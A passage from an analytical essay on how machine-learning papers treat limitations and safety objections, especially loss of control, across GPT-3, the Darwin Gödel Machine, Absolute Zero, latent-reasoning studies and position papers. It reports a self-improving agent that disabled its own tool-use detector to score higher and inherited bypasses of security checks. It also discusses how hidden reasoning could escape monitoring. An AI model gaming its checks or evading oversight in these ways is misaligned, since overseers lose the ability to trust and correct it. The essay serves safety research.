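Thaeprasit and colleagues warn that the order of two passages doesn't prove they are related, and that their study can't confirm what authors intended. Convention alone could also produce both patterns, because many writers open a section by restating their results and close it with plans for further work, and shuffling removes that order. A better test would compare limitations sections with other sections that open and close in the same way.

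In 90 papers from 2025, coders found softening language but no stated limitation in the sections they examined. In the cases the researchers describe, authors wrote that extending the work beyond certain conditions "remains an area for future exploration", and left readers to infer that the authors had tested only those conditions. A hurried reader could miss the limitation, whether or not the authors intended that.

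These patterns mostly concern technical weaknesses. Only 246 sections (1.5 percent) mentioned potential misuse, and 228 (1.4 percent) mentioned broader societal and ethical risks, so the study can't show whether authors soften safety objections in the same way. It does suggest that authors sometimes try a mitigation rather than only promise one. The researchers tracked what came after a privacy or security risk in 80 cases, and 16 of these were followed directly by a mitigation that the authors had already tried. If authors only proposed a mitigation, the coders classified it as future work. Misuse isn't among the seven kinds of limitation most often followed by a mitigation already tried.

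### Research that presumes its own benefit

Researchers can also rely on the net-benefit argument without stating it. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues, 2023) argues that people often assume research on fairness, transparency and similar subjects is inherently beneficial. Researchers in these areas were among those who called for impact statements, yet in 2023 their own conferences didn't explicitly require them, and many of their papers had none.

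Olteanu and colleagues describe several ways in which well-meant work can do harm. A fairness method can help legitimize a system that nobody should build, such as software that claims to recognize criminals by their faces. That software would be unacceptable even if its errors fell equally on every group. Researchers who pay crowdworkers to label hateful posts may look after the workers in their own study, but their paper also recommends the practice to companies that may take less care.

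Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how common the presumption is. Thaeprasit and colleagues provide some evidence against it. Papers in human-centered language processing reported societal and ethical risks 5.8 times as often as expected, and papers on ethics, bias and fairness reported privacy and security risks 2.8 times as often. These researchers seem to think about harm more than their colleagues do, although the baseline rate of reporting is very low.

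The claimed benefit may not arrive. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research on AI bias, reports that 169 of 189 papers (89.4 percent) offered no way to put their proposed mitigations or recommendations into practice. A study that only measures bias can still be useful, since someone has to find a problem before anyone can fix it. But authors who count reduced discrimination as a benefit of their paper are relying on others to achieve it.

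The same presumption can protect capabilities research that its authors consider safety work, since calling a training method "alignment" or "responsible AI" doesn't show how much harm it prevents or adds.

Olteanu and colleagues advise authors to list possible harms before thinking about remedies, because people who do both at once may concentrate on the harms they know how to fix. In their own article's adverse impact statement, they acknowledge that more requirements could overwhelm researchers or discourage them from working on responsible AI at all. They say the requirements have benefits and suggest trying different formats, but they don't estimate whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. That omission is easier to excuse than it would be for a model that anyone can download and keep, because a conference could drop the requirements after a year if they worked badly.

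## How papers on general-purpose, self-improving and latent-reasoning systems treat loss of control

Critics have raised loss of control as an objection to three kinds of capabilities research: large general-purpose models, agents that improve themselves, and models that reason in internal states instead of readable text. This section covers papers from these areas because the objection clearly applies to them. For the first two kinds, it discusses prominent papers that introduced a new system, including one that gives the objection a section of its main text. For the third, it uses two studies that tested whether people can read the hidden reasoning and a survey that promotes the approach. This selection shows how authors answer the objection, but not how often they do.

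### GPT-3 and the longest impact statement of 2020

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as earlier models of its kind. It was trained only to predict the next piece of text. A user gives it a new task by writing an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples, and the model continues the text with its parameters unchanged. Earlier models usually needed further training for each task, so a single model that could translate, answer questions and write news articles was a large gain in capability.

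The loss-of-control objection to this kind of work is that developers enlarge a model and then find out what it can do, rather than choosing its abilities one at a time. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that models show unexpected and qualitatively different behavior as they become more competent, and that a loss of control becomes more likely when new abilities or goals appear unexpectedly. In 2020 the objection was mainly about where the method might lead, because GPT-3 itself only produced text and tended to lose coherence over long passages.

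According to Ashurst and colleagues, the paper's 4,337-word impact statement was the longest at NeurIPS 2020, where the median was 138 words. The preprint's impact section covers misuse, bias and, more briefly, energy. The conference reviewers list the same topics in their comments on the submitted version.

In the part on misuse, Brown and colleagues use a method from computer security: they identify threats, then judge how likely and how damaging each one is. They list spam, phishing, misinformation and fraudulent essays, among other misuses. They monitored forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation, and found talk of misusing GPT-2, the previous model, but no successful misuse. Professional threat analysts they consulted reported no visible change in how state-sponsored groups operated.

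"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tests GPT-3 for gender bias by giving it openings such as "The detective was a" and checking whether a male or a female word is more likely to follow. A male word was more likely for 83 percent of the 388 occupations tested. The paper also reports related tests on race and religion, and estimates that the trained model could generate 100 pages of text for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. Few other authors at the conference are likely to have put this much work into the consequences of their own system.

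Neither this section nor the one on limitations mentions loss of control, although three passages come close. In the first, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the model's decisions are "not easily interpretable", that its confidence may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and that it keeps the biases of its training data. They single out bias as being of special concern to society and treat the other two as technical weaknesses.

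"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports analysts' assessment that methods for "controlling" what language models write are at a very early stage, and gives this as a reason sophisticated attackers may not find the models worth using. Someone worried about loss of control would see the same fact as a danger. The paper also suggests that a useful system, such as a virtual assistant, may be better understood as acting toward goals than as only predicting text. It presents this as a way past the limits of text prediction and doesn't discuss whether a system that pursues goals would be harder to correct.

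Brown and colleagues did not write about loss of control, though they could have done so with no more speculation than their discussion of misuse required. They predicted that researchers would eventually develop models reliable and steerable enough to interest malicious users, and they expected this to create challenges for the whole field. In 2020, however, it was reasonable to think that a model that only completed text posed little risk of escaping human control, and they wrote that they had chosen to focus on two of numerous impacts.

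The statement covers the subjects somebody was working on, and the paper's list of contributions doesn't assign anyone to loss of control, which may explain why the statement leaves it out. According to the list, Sandhini Agarwal analyzed fairness, Ariel Herbert-Voss analyzed malicious use, Gretchen Krueger edited and challenged the policy sections, and Jack Clark led the work on ethical impacts.

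The four reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) all praise the paper's discussion of impact, but none mentions loss of control. One reviewer thought the discussion could make a great NeurIPS paper by itself. Another wanted more of it in the main text and suggested moving some experiments to the appendix to make room. The most enthusiastic reviewer listed among the paper's strengths that it brings the field much closer to a system that performs many tasks "with little to no supervision".

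*What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), which introduced the large Korean model HyperCLOVA, uses the same three headings in its impact statement. Its examples are local and concrete, including Luda, a chatbot that gave biased and offensive replies about gender and race.

### From conference papers to system cards

Companies now publish much of their safety analysis in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Other researchers now cite the card as their source for some models. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, cites the system card for o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

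Conference rules apply only to submitted papers. A company that publishes a system card on its own website doesn't have to include an impact statement or answer a checklist, and no ethics reviewer can ask it to add a missing topic. A system card can still be more informative than a conference statement, because the company can test the actual product and isn't limited to eight or nine pages. But the company also decides which tests to run and which results to publish.

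System cards are also a poor substitute when the result is a method. A card describes one company's model with that company's safeguards, but the loss-of-control objection to a new way of training agents covers its use by anyone who might adopt it, including people with no safeguards. The paper that introduces the method is the natural place to answer that objection.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

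Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The agent is ordinary Python code wrapped around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose parameters stay fixed. It starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then works in rounds:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents that have high scores and few descendants.
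2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks the team used from SWE-bench, a test based on open-source software projects. The original agent had solved 20 percent. The improvements also worked when the team replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original agent then scored 19 percent and the improved one 59.5 percent.

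The objection is that no person designs these changes, and each round builds on earlier ones. The result could be a program that is too complicated for people to check and was kept because it scores well rather than because it does what they want. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection themselves, writing that the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations" and that increasingly complex internal logic could hinder "human understanding, oversight, and control".

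In the March 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues address safety in about 500 words of the main text and continue in an ethics statement and the appendices. They ran every agent under strict time limits in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't easily affect other computers. The agents could change only their own Python code, and the archive recorded every change. Zhang and colleagues report "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" and add that future versions of the method could improve safety if safety counted towards the score.

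These safeguards address the concern that the experiment itself might have gone wrong, but they do less to address concerns about the method. The sandbox protects the team's own computers, as the protected laboratories did in most of the hacking papers that Happe examined. However, the team is also releasing its code. It promises to include a sandbox by default and advises against running the system without one, but other users can remove the sandbox.

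An appendix reports an experiment that bears directly on the objection. When its input became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a test command and a successful result without running anything. The team had the system work on this problem for 150 rounds. To detect fabricated calls, the agent's program logged special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2, and the researchers hid the checking code from it.

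One agent scored 1.67 with honest methods, such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications because it had stopped logging the markers that the detector looked for, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer find them. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking and report that it happened more often when the checking code was visible.

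This result can be explained without a plan to deceive anyone. The comments in the new code describe a switch to a structured log format, which a programmer might make for innocent reasons. The switch happened to disable a check, the score went up, and the system kept the change. The team's own safety discussion describes this process, which took two steps in this case.

Zhang and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the episode and printing the lines of code that caused it. The archive let them trace the change. But the safety discussion in the main text mentions this experiment only as a preliminary attempt to develop countermeasures to false tool use. A reader who stops there learns that the system might make AI safer and that the team found no malicious behavior. The paper describes the disabled detector in an appendix, more than 60 pages into the document. ICLR, whose code of ethics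 the team affirms, doesn't require reviewers to read appendices.

Other passages weaken the reassurance. The abstract lists human oversight among the precautions, and the safety discussion describes active monitoring of code changes, but the team writes in an appendix on future work that the system evaluates proposed changes "without any human intervention". Both can be true if people look at the changes afterwards, but by the time they find a bad one, other agents may have inherited it.

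The team also argues that the work stayed safe because of the sandbox and "the current limitations of frontier" models. Elsewhere it is confident that the work "was never unsafe" but accepts that larger versions could be. Its plans for future work include agents that rewrite the scripts used to train their underlying model, agents that work outside programming, and agents that change the rules for selecting other agents. Each would remove one of the restrictions the safety discussion relies on. The models' limits are even less permanent, since anyone with the code can connect it to a newer model, as the team did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

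In the ethics statement, the team also claims that the benefits of the research outweigh the risks. It names two benefits, better methods for controlled self-improvement and a demonstration of practical safeguards, but doesn't estimate the benefits or the risks.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues removed people from a different part of the process, supplying the training problems. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems that human experts have written or collected. In *Absolute Zero*, one model invents programming problems and tries to solve them, and a program that runs Python code checks the answers. The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For inventing a problem, it earns more the less often its own attempts succeed, as long as some do. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the reward is 0.75. If all succeed or all fail, the reward is zero, because the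 problem is too easy or too hard to learn from.

The method worked well for its time. One model with about 7 billion parameters trained only on programming problems it had generated itself, yet its average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent.

The loss-of-control objection is that people no longer decide what the system practices, so they have less influence on what it becomes. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues argue that if AI surpasses human intelligence, "tasks provided by humans may offer limited learning potential". They also contrast their method with research on how a weak teacher might supervise a stronger learner, and propose checkable rewards as a possibly more reliable guide. This only partly answers the objection, because a Python program can check whether an answer is correct but not whether the model would let people retrain it or switch it off.

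The paper explicitly discusses safety only in a bullet point in the introduction, a few sentences in the results and a three-sentence limitation near the end. In the limitation, the paper acknowledges that it does not address how people could safely manage a system built from parts that improve themselves. It says the method still needs oversight and leaves the problem to future research.

Zhao and colleagues report several worrying passages in their system's reasoning, including one they call the "uh-oh moment". In it, a version of the system based on Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

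The sentence is weak evidence. Language models sometimes produce lines that sound like science fiction, and the discussion doesn't include a rate or a comparison with the same model before training. Without those, nobody can tell whether the method caused the behavior. The team had both models and could easily have counted such passages in a few thousand answers from each. It released its code, models and logs, so others can do the count.

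In response to the same objection, Zhang and colleagues describe safeguards and conclude that their experiment was safe, while Zhao and colleagues concede that they have no solution. The concession is under 80 words long but gives readers a fairly accurate idea of what remains unsolved.

### What later work on self-improvement adds

Research from 2026 supports the objection more strongly than the evidence available to either team. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can rewrite both its own procedure for making improvements and a second agent that performs the tasks. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which programs normally reject because no independent party has vouched for them. In response, the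 first agent added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of problems.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) treats the persistence of a mistake after its cause is gone as the main difference between ordinary failures and failures in self-improving systems. It compares two coding agents that both find a way around a permission rule. One uses the workaround once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a skill, gets a high score and uses it again, and a model trained on that agent's work may learn the same shortcut. An evaluation of a single answer could give both agents the same mark.

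A sandbox doesn't prevent this kind of failure, because the code can cause harm later, when people take it out of the sandbox and use it. A better safeguard would be a separate set of safety tests that every new agent must pass before it joins the archive. Gong and colleagues similarly recommend including security checks in the selection of updates.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, coded the full text of 114 studies to measure what evidence they contain. In 90 of them, researchers described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Researchers tested the final system on something beyond the tasks used to develop it in 90 percent of these studies, but evaluated two or more complete reruns of the improvement process in only 22 percent. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better procedure for making improvements, only 4 compared an earlier and a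 later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget.

This audit concerns claims of improvement, so it doesn't show how many of the papers mention loss of control. But the lack of reruns matters for safety too, because if a process gives different results each time, one harmless run is little evidence that the next will be harmless. Chen and colleagues also describe a study in which a model judged its own work and accepted more and more of its answers, while a hidden test showed no gain in accuracy. People who watched only the model's verdicts would have believed that it was improving.

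Pu and colleagues judged that, in the literature they surveyed, researchers evaluating reusable improvement procedures focused more on capability gains than on whether the system still obeyed its constraints and people could still intervene. They give no percentage, but their judgment fits the papers by Zhang and Zhao, whose main experiments measured performance on programming and mathematics.

No single paper could settle the objection about loss of control. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting where a working group tried to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks the proposals differed so much because the participants imagined different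 outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, and others imagined systems whose reasoning people couldn't follow at all.

Conitzer also explains why human approval of each step might not be enough. People could lose track of what is happening and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to judges who defer when a computer labels a defendant "high-risk". Authors can't be expected to resolve all this in a methods paper, but they can report who approved changes, what those people could understand, and whether anyone ever rejected a change that had raised the score.

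### Reasoning without a readable record

Most reasoning models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, takes time and computing power to produce. Latent reasoning models work through intermediate steps without putting them into words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes how Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, does this. At each step, the network computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state. An ordinary model converts the hidden state into a word, while Coconut feeds it straight back in as the next input and returns to words only for the final answer.

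The model first trains on written solutions. Training then replaces the written steps with hidden ones, one at a time, until no written steps remain. CODI, a related method, trains two versions together, one that writes its steps and one that doesn't, and pushes them toward the same internal state at a key point. On one set of logic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's copy of Coconut generated 9 tokens (words, parts of words or hidden steps) per problem, while a model that wrote out its reasoning generated 93. Both were right about 99 percent of the time.

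The objection to latent reasoning is that it removes a record people could have used to notice bad behavior. If a model plans to cheat on a task, it may write the plan down, and a person or another program can read it. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 for preserving this possibility, which they call chain-of-thought monitorability. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite their argument. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues also cite it in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), where they write that latent models "remove the primary artifact available for monitoring and oversight". Conitzer mentions Yudkowsky and Soares's story of an AI takeover, in which the system's thoughts drift into a different kind of language, so safeguards that look for bad thoughts no longer work.

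Written reasoning can be a useful record even if parts of it are false. Supporters of latent reasoning can argue that the record is unreliable, and both 2026 studies acknowledge that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. The objection to latent reasoning is unusually specific to the method, because omitting the words both saves computation and causes the possible harm.

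*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that promotes latent-reasoning methods, presents the trade-off between text and hidden states mainly as a gain. It says that text offers "direct human readability and verifiability" and that hidden states lack direct human legibility. It then describes conversion into readable signals as a source of redundant computation that latent methods avoid. This description is useful to an engineer who wants a faster model, but a reader concerned about oversight would want to know how much harder that model is to monitor.

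Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the hidden steps are really unreadable. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and gave each six hidden steps per problem. They translated every hidden step into the ten vocabulary items closest to it. In one problem, a woman solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The translated steps included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the total time in minutes.

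On arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly, a search program found complete correct solutions of this kind 65 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a way to recover the reasoning without knowing the solution in advance. They guessed what a hidden step contained, changed the problem, and checked whether the translation changed as expected. This succeeded for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones.

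These results weaken the claim that latent reasoning can't be read. For oversight, though, the cases where it can't be read matter more than those where it can, since people most need to read a model's reasoning when something has gone wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that unreadable steps could serve as a warning of a wrong answer. That might help catch ordinary mistakes, but not necessarily a model that reaches the correct answer by forbidden means.

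Aswal and colleagues question whether the translated steps reveal the model's reasoning at all. They compared Coconut and CODI with control models, including one that uses learned filler tokens instead of feeding its hidden states back in. This control also showed the readable patterns, which it shouldn't have if they came from latent reasoning. On arithmetic, the control's hidden positions matched the correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's.

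The team also removed the hidden steps and measured how many answers were still correct. The table gives the results for models based on GPT-2 Small.

| Model | Logic problems, with hidden steps | Logic problems, without | Arithmetic, with hidden steps | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

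The hidden steps made almost no difference on the logic problems, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same in their own experiments. An earlier account held that Coconut solves such problems by exploring several paths at once in its hidden states. Someone monitoring those states would have seen what looked like a search, even though the model could have given the same answers without it.

The hidden steps clearly matter on arithmetic, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that people can extract meaningful numbers from the steps. Aswal and colleagues add that finding a number there doesn't prove the model used it, and conclude that hidden thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test with altered problems goes further than simple translation because it shows the content responds to the problem, but it doesn't show that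 the final answer depends on that content.

Neither study settles the matter for large models. Six hidden steps on a school arithmetic problem are much easier to read than thousands of steps in a day-long task, and the arithmetic problems have known solutions to look for. A more direct test would be to train a model to have a known bad habit, such as copying answers from a file it isn't supposed to open, and compare how often monitors catch it in written and in hidden reasoning. Researchers who introduce a latent method could run this test on their own model and report the result alongside the savings in computation.

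### A risk form written for safety papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika had already proposed a more systematic way to discuss such dangers. Their 2022 guide to existential risk, or x-risk, includes a form called an X-Risk Sheet, which they designed to help researchers analyze "their safety research papers" rather than ordinary capabilities papers. This focus fits one of the guide's main concerns, that attempts to make AI safer can backfire if they also make it more capable. None of the four conference venues requires a sheet, and Zhang and colleagues wrote their safety discussion without one.

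The concepts behind the sheet would suit capabilities papers too. Hendrycks and Mazeika calculate risk by multiplying the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability, then dividing by their ability to cope. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the narrow range of permitted changes reduced the hazard, the sandbox reduced exposure, and the archive improved the ability to cope because the team could return to an earlier agent. A user who runs the code without a sandbox, on a stronger model and with permission to change more, loses some of each protection. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that if people lose control of a powerful system altogether, their ability to cope may be zero.

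Hendrycks and Mazeika also measure reliability in "nines". A system that works safely with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. The scale helps quantify statements such as "no evidence of harmful behavior". One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents. Even assuming that all 80 were harmless, that they were independent of one another, and that the researchers would have noticed any harm, up to about 3.7 percent of agents could be harmful at 95 percent confidence, which is about 1.4 nines. The real evidence is weaker because the agents share ancestors. That level of reliability may be good enough for a coding experiment in a sandbox, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that an existential catastrophe can't be tolerated even once.

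Their guide also answers a common objection to asking for this kind of analysis, that nobody can trace a path from a general method to a catastrophe. They think it is a mistake to demand such a path, because accidents in complex systems usually have several interacting causes. They suggest that researchers instead discuss how their work affects contributing factors, such as the quality of monitoring, the cost of safety features and competitive pressure. A paper on latent reasoning could do this in a sentence or two by stating that its method makes models cheaper to run and harder to monitor.

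## Alternative-views sections in position papers

The alternative-views section of a position paper is the only place where conferences ask authors to answer people who disagree with their conclusions. Elsewhere, authors can admit that their method makes models cheaper to run and harder to monitor without answering a critic who concludes that they shouldn't share it.

An impact statement can consist entirely of predictions, such as that autonomous agents could speed up medical research and could also help criminals. In an alternative-views section, the same authors would have to present an opposing conclusion, such as that nobody should build these agents until people can reliably stop them, and explain why they reject it. The section can therefore cover the part of a safety objection that impact statements usually leave out, which is the claim about what the authors should do. But the authors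 choose which opposing view to discuss, and no rule requires them to choose one based on safety concerns.

### What ICML and NeurIPS ask for

ICML didn't ask for alternative views when it opened its position track in 2024. Position papers had to meet the same requirements as ordinary papers, which that year included an impact statement. In 2025 ICML made an alternative-views section compulsory and the impact statement optional. Two days before the deadline, it clarified that the section had to be in the main body, not an appendix.

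| Conference | Alternative views | Impact statement or checklist |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | Not mentioned | Impact statement required |
| ICML 2025 | Required: one or more "viable" opposing positions | Impact statement optional |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Optional, "if appropriate" | No checklist |
| ICML 2026 | Required: one or more "credible" opposing positions | Impact statement not required |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Encouraged but not required | No checklist |

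Since 2025, both conferences have told authors not to use strawmen. ICML reviewers also judge the section as one of their criteria. For 2026, ICML added that a position must be "falsifiable" and defendable against credible alternatives.

ICML excuses position papers from the impact statement because the paper itself should explain the impact. That makes sense for a paper on how to regulate AI, but authors who call for more autonomous agents can spend eight pages on the benefits and choose an opposing view that differs only on which algorithm to use. NeurIPS requires neither a checklist nor an opposing view, so a position paper there can recommend more autonomous AI without mentioning harm or disagreement, unless a reviewer complains.

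Both conferences allow position papers to argue that some research should stop. One of their joke examples of a properly worded title is "Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning".

### A test for a fair opponent

A rule against strawmen is hard to apply without a way to recognize one. Four questions help:

1. Would people who hold the opposing view accept the description of it?
2. Is it their strongest argument?
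3. Does the reply meet that argument, or a different one?
4. Does the paper change its own claim as a result, for instance by narrowing it or adding a condition?

A paper isn't always at fault for leaving its recommendation unchanged after considering an objection, since some objections are wrong. Authors may also have changed their claim while drafting, which readers can't see. But if a paper describes a serious objection and recommends exactly what it would have recommended without it, the alternative-views section probably adds little to the paper's argument.

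No published content analysis of alternative-views sections appears to exist. The closest study, *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026), examined 191 position papers from 2025, including rejected ones that were still public. It used an AI model to record eight things about each paper, such as its main type of claim and its evidence, but not how the paper treated opposing views.

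They found that only 1 of the 191 papers explicitly stated what observation would undermine its position, although the AI model could generate one for every paper. This bears on the last question in the test, because readers can't easily tell whether any objection could have changed the authors' minds if the authors don't say what would.

Yang and colleagues' position paper has an alternative-views section that shows the form can work. They found that three quarters of the papers they studied proposed changes to existing practice, and they want NeurIPS to ask for more papers that set new directions. One opposing view in their section is that criticism has to come first, so plenty of it is a healthy sign. They support this view with historical examples, such as researchers having to see what was wrong with older networks before the transformer could replace them. They then accept part of the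 argument and ask for new directions alongside criticism.

The paper describes the alternative view better than it answers it. It suggests in reply that new directions may not follow unless the conference asks for them, but its data cover a single year and can't show what follows criticism.

### Papers that favor more capable AI

Four papers from 2024 to 2026 that favor more capable or more autonomous AI illustrate how position papers respond when the obvious objections are about safety. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how common any fault is.

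*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI can't become superhuman across many tasks unless it keeps producing discoveries that an observer would find both new and learnable. ICML published the paper before it required an alternative-views section, and the paper doesn't have one. It does have a full section on safety, which covers dangerous actions by the system, people's ability to understand and guide it, society's ability to adapt, and risks that emerge from the whole process.

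Hughes and colleagues treat avoiding these dangers as a design requirement. They write that a system with such problems is "not one we should be striving to build". They also argue that a system people can't understand would fail their definition of open-endedness, because people could no longer learn from it. If so, safety and capability would have much the same requirements.

The definition is too weak to support that. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be an observer's error in predicting the system's *T*th product after seeing the first *t*. The system is learnable if seeing more always lowers the expected error:

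E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, and an observer's expected error for the hundredth product is 0.90 after seeing fifty products and 0.89 after seeing sixty. This satisfies the inequality, but the observer still understands very little. Under the definition of novelty, whenever an observer stops watching, a less predictable product is always still to come. This would be true for an inspector who approved the system after fifty products. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such systems are increasingly unpredictable by design.

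People who think nobody should build superhuman AI yet would probably accept Hughes and colleagues' account of the dangers, but the paper doesn't conclude that development should wait. The strongest argument for waiting is that capability may arrive before the safety problems are solved. Hughes and colleagues reply only that researchers should pursue the two "in tandem", since the right safety methods may depend on the system's design. This justifies doing some of the work together, but it leaves open what a laboratory should do if safety falls behind.

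For risks that nobody can foresee, the paper proposes systems that adapt to failures as they arise. This assumes that people will still be able to adapt, which someone worried about loss of control doubts. Still, the paper partly passes the last question, because its safety requirements limit what it recommends building.

Authors writing about open-ended AI can now cite a real opponent. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* among its ICML 2026 papers. Judging by its title, the paper might accept joint research but not joint release.

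In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that agents should take over more of the decisions about what to learn, how to learn it and whether it is working, because procedures fixed by people stop being useful as agents improve. ICML accepted the paper even though its required "Alternative Views" section presents no opposing view. In that section, they review earlier research on machines that reason about their own reasoning, say that recent work of this kind complements their position, and present their proposal as a possible route to the open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues want.

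The best objection to Liu and van der Schaar's proposal appears outside the alternative-views section, under open questions. They write that unchecked self-improvement could lead to misalignment with human values, and that agents learning with full autonomy could develop unsafe behavior. They conclude that people and agents should share control, perhaps with a gradual handover as agents earn trust. This differs considerably from a simple call for more autonomy, so the paper does better on the last question than its alternative-views section suggests.

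They call continuous human monitoring a bottleneck that slows progress. A critic worried about loss of control would still object that the delay is useful, because it gives people time to notice a bad change before the agent builds on it.

Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Scaling LLM Agents Requires Asymptotic Analysis with LLM Primitives*, recommend studying how the computation a system of agents needs grows with the size of its task. They answer three genuine objections: that people would do this analysis anyway, that developers can simply optimize each system to use less computation, and that superintelligent AI will soon do the job better than people could. The third objection presents superintelligence as a reason the research might be unnecessary, not as a reason for caution.

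Meyerson and Qiu admit there are "surely more and stronger" views than the ones they discuss. Leaving out safety is more excusable in their paper than in the others, because they recommend a way to analyze agents and don't argue for giving agents more freedom. But the analysis is meant to make large systems of agents affordable, and a critic could object to that goal.

The introduction to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls one side of the debate "doomers" and says they foresee a future in which people are subordinate to "artificial overlords". Few researchers who worry about loss of control would accept either the name or the summary. The introduction then proposes that the field replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with adaptability, meaning how fast a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn. This change doesn't answer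 the worry, because a system that quickly outperforms people at almost any new task could be just as hard to control.

None of the four papers presents and answers the view that people should not build the technology, or should not build it yet. Hughes and colleagues, and Liu and van der Schaar, clearly knew about the dangers but discussed them as problems for their own side to solve, which is easier than answering someone who wants them to stop.

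Authors answer a security objection when they need the agreement of people who would raise it. In one ICML 2026 abstract, researchers ask companies to let customers steer language models with lists of numbers as well as text. A company might refuse for fear of leaking its model, so the researchers argue that the change need not fundamentally increase that risk. People who might object to more autonomous agents usually have no such power to refuse.

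### Papers that favor restraint

Three other abstracts from ICML's 2026 track give some idea of which opponents authors choose when they want limits on AI, but abstracts are too short to show how fairly the full papers treat those opponents.

Guan-Ming Chiu wants researchers to routinely report the carbon footprint of their experiments. The abstract addresses two objections, that measurement is complicated and that groups with little money would struggle with it. Chiu's proposal makes concessions to both by accepting approximate estimates and phasing in the reporting over three stages.

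Ted Fujimoto and a coauthor argue that AI researchers should lead arms control efforts for military AI. They criticize researchers who concentrate on the long-term effects of superintelligence, but those researchers also worry about AI's dangers. Someone who believes that military AI makes a country safer would be a harder opponent. Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system to reduce the computation AI uses, and they name no opponent in their abstract.

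None of these abstracts mentions the main argument for more capable AI, that it could greatly speed up science and medicine. On this limited evidence, authors who favor restraint are no more likely than other authors to address the strongest opposing argument, though Chiu's concessions are easy to see.

The more absolute a paper's position is, the more it needs to address a strong opposing argument. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) could address Liu and van der Schaar's argument that human supervision can't keep pace as agents learn. A fair reply would have to show either that supervision can keep pace or that it is worth the lost speed.

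### Whether requiring an opponent helps

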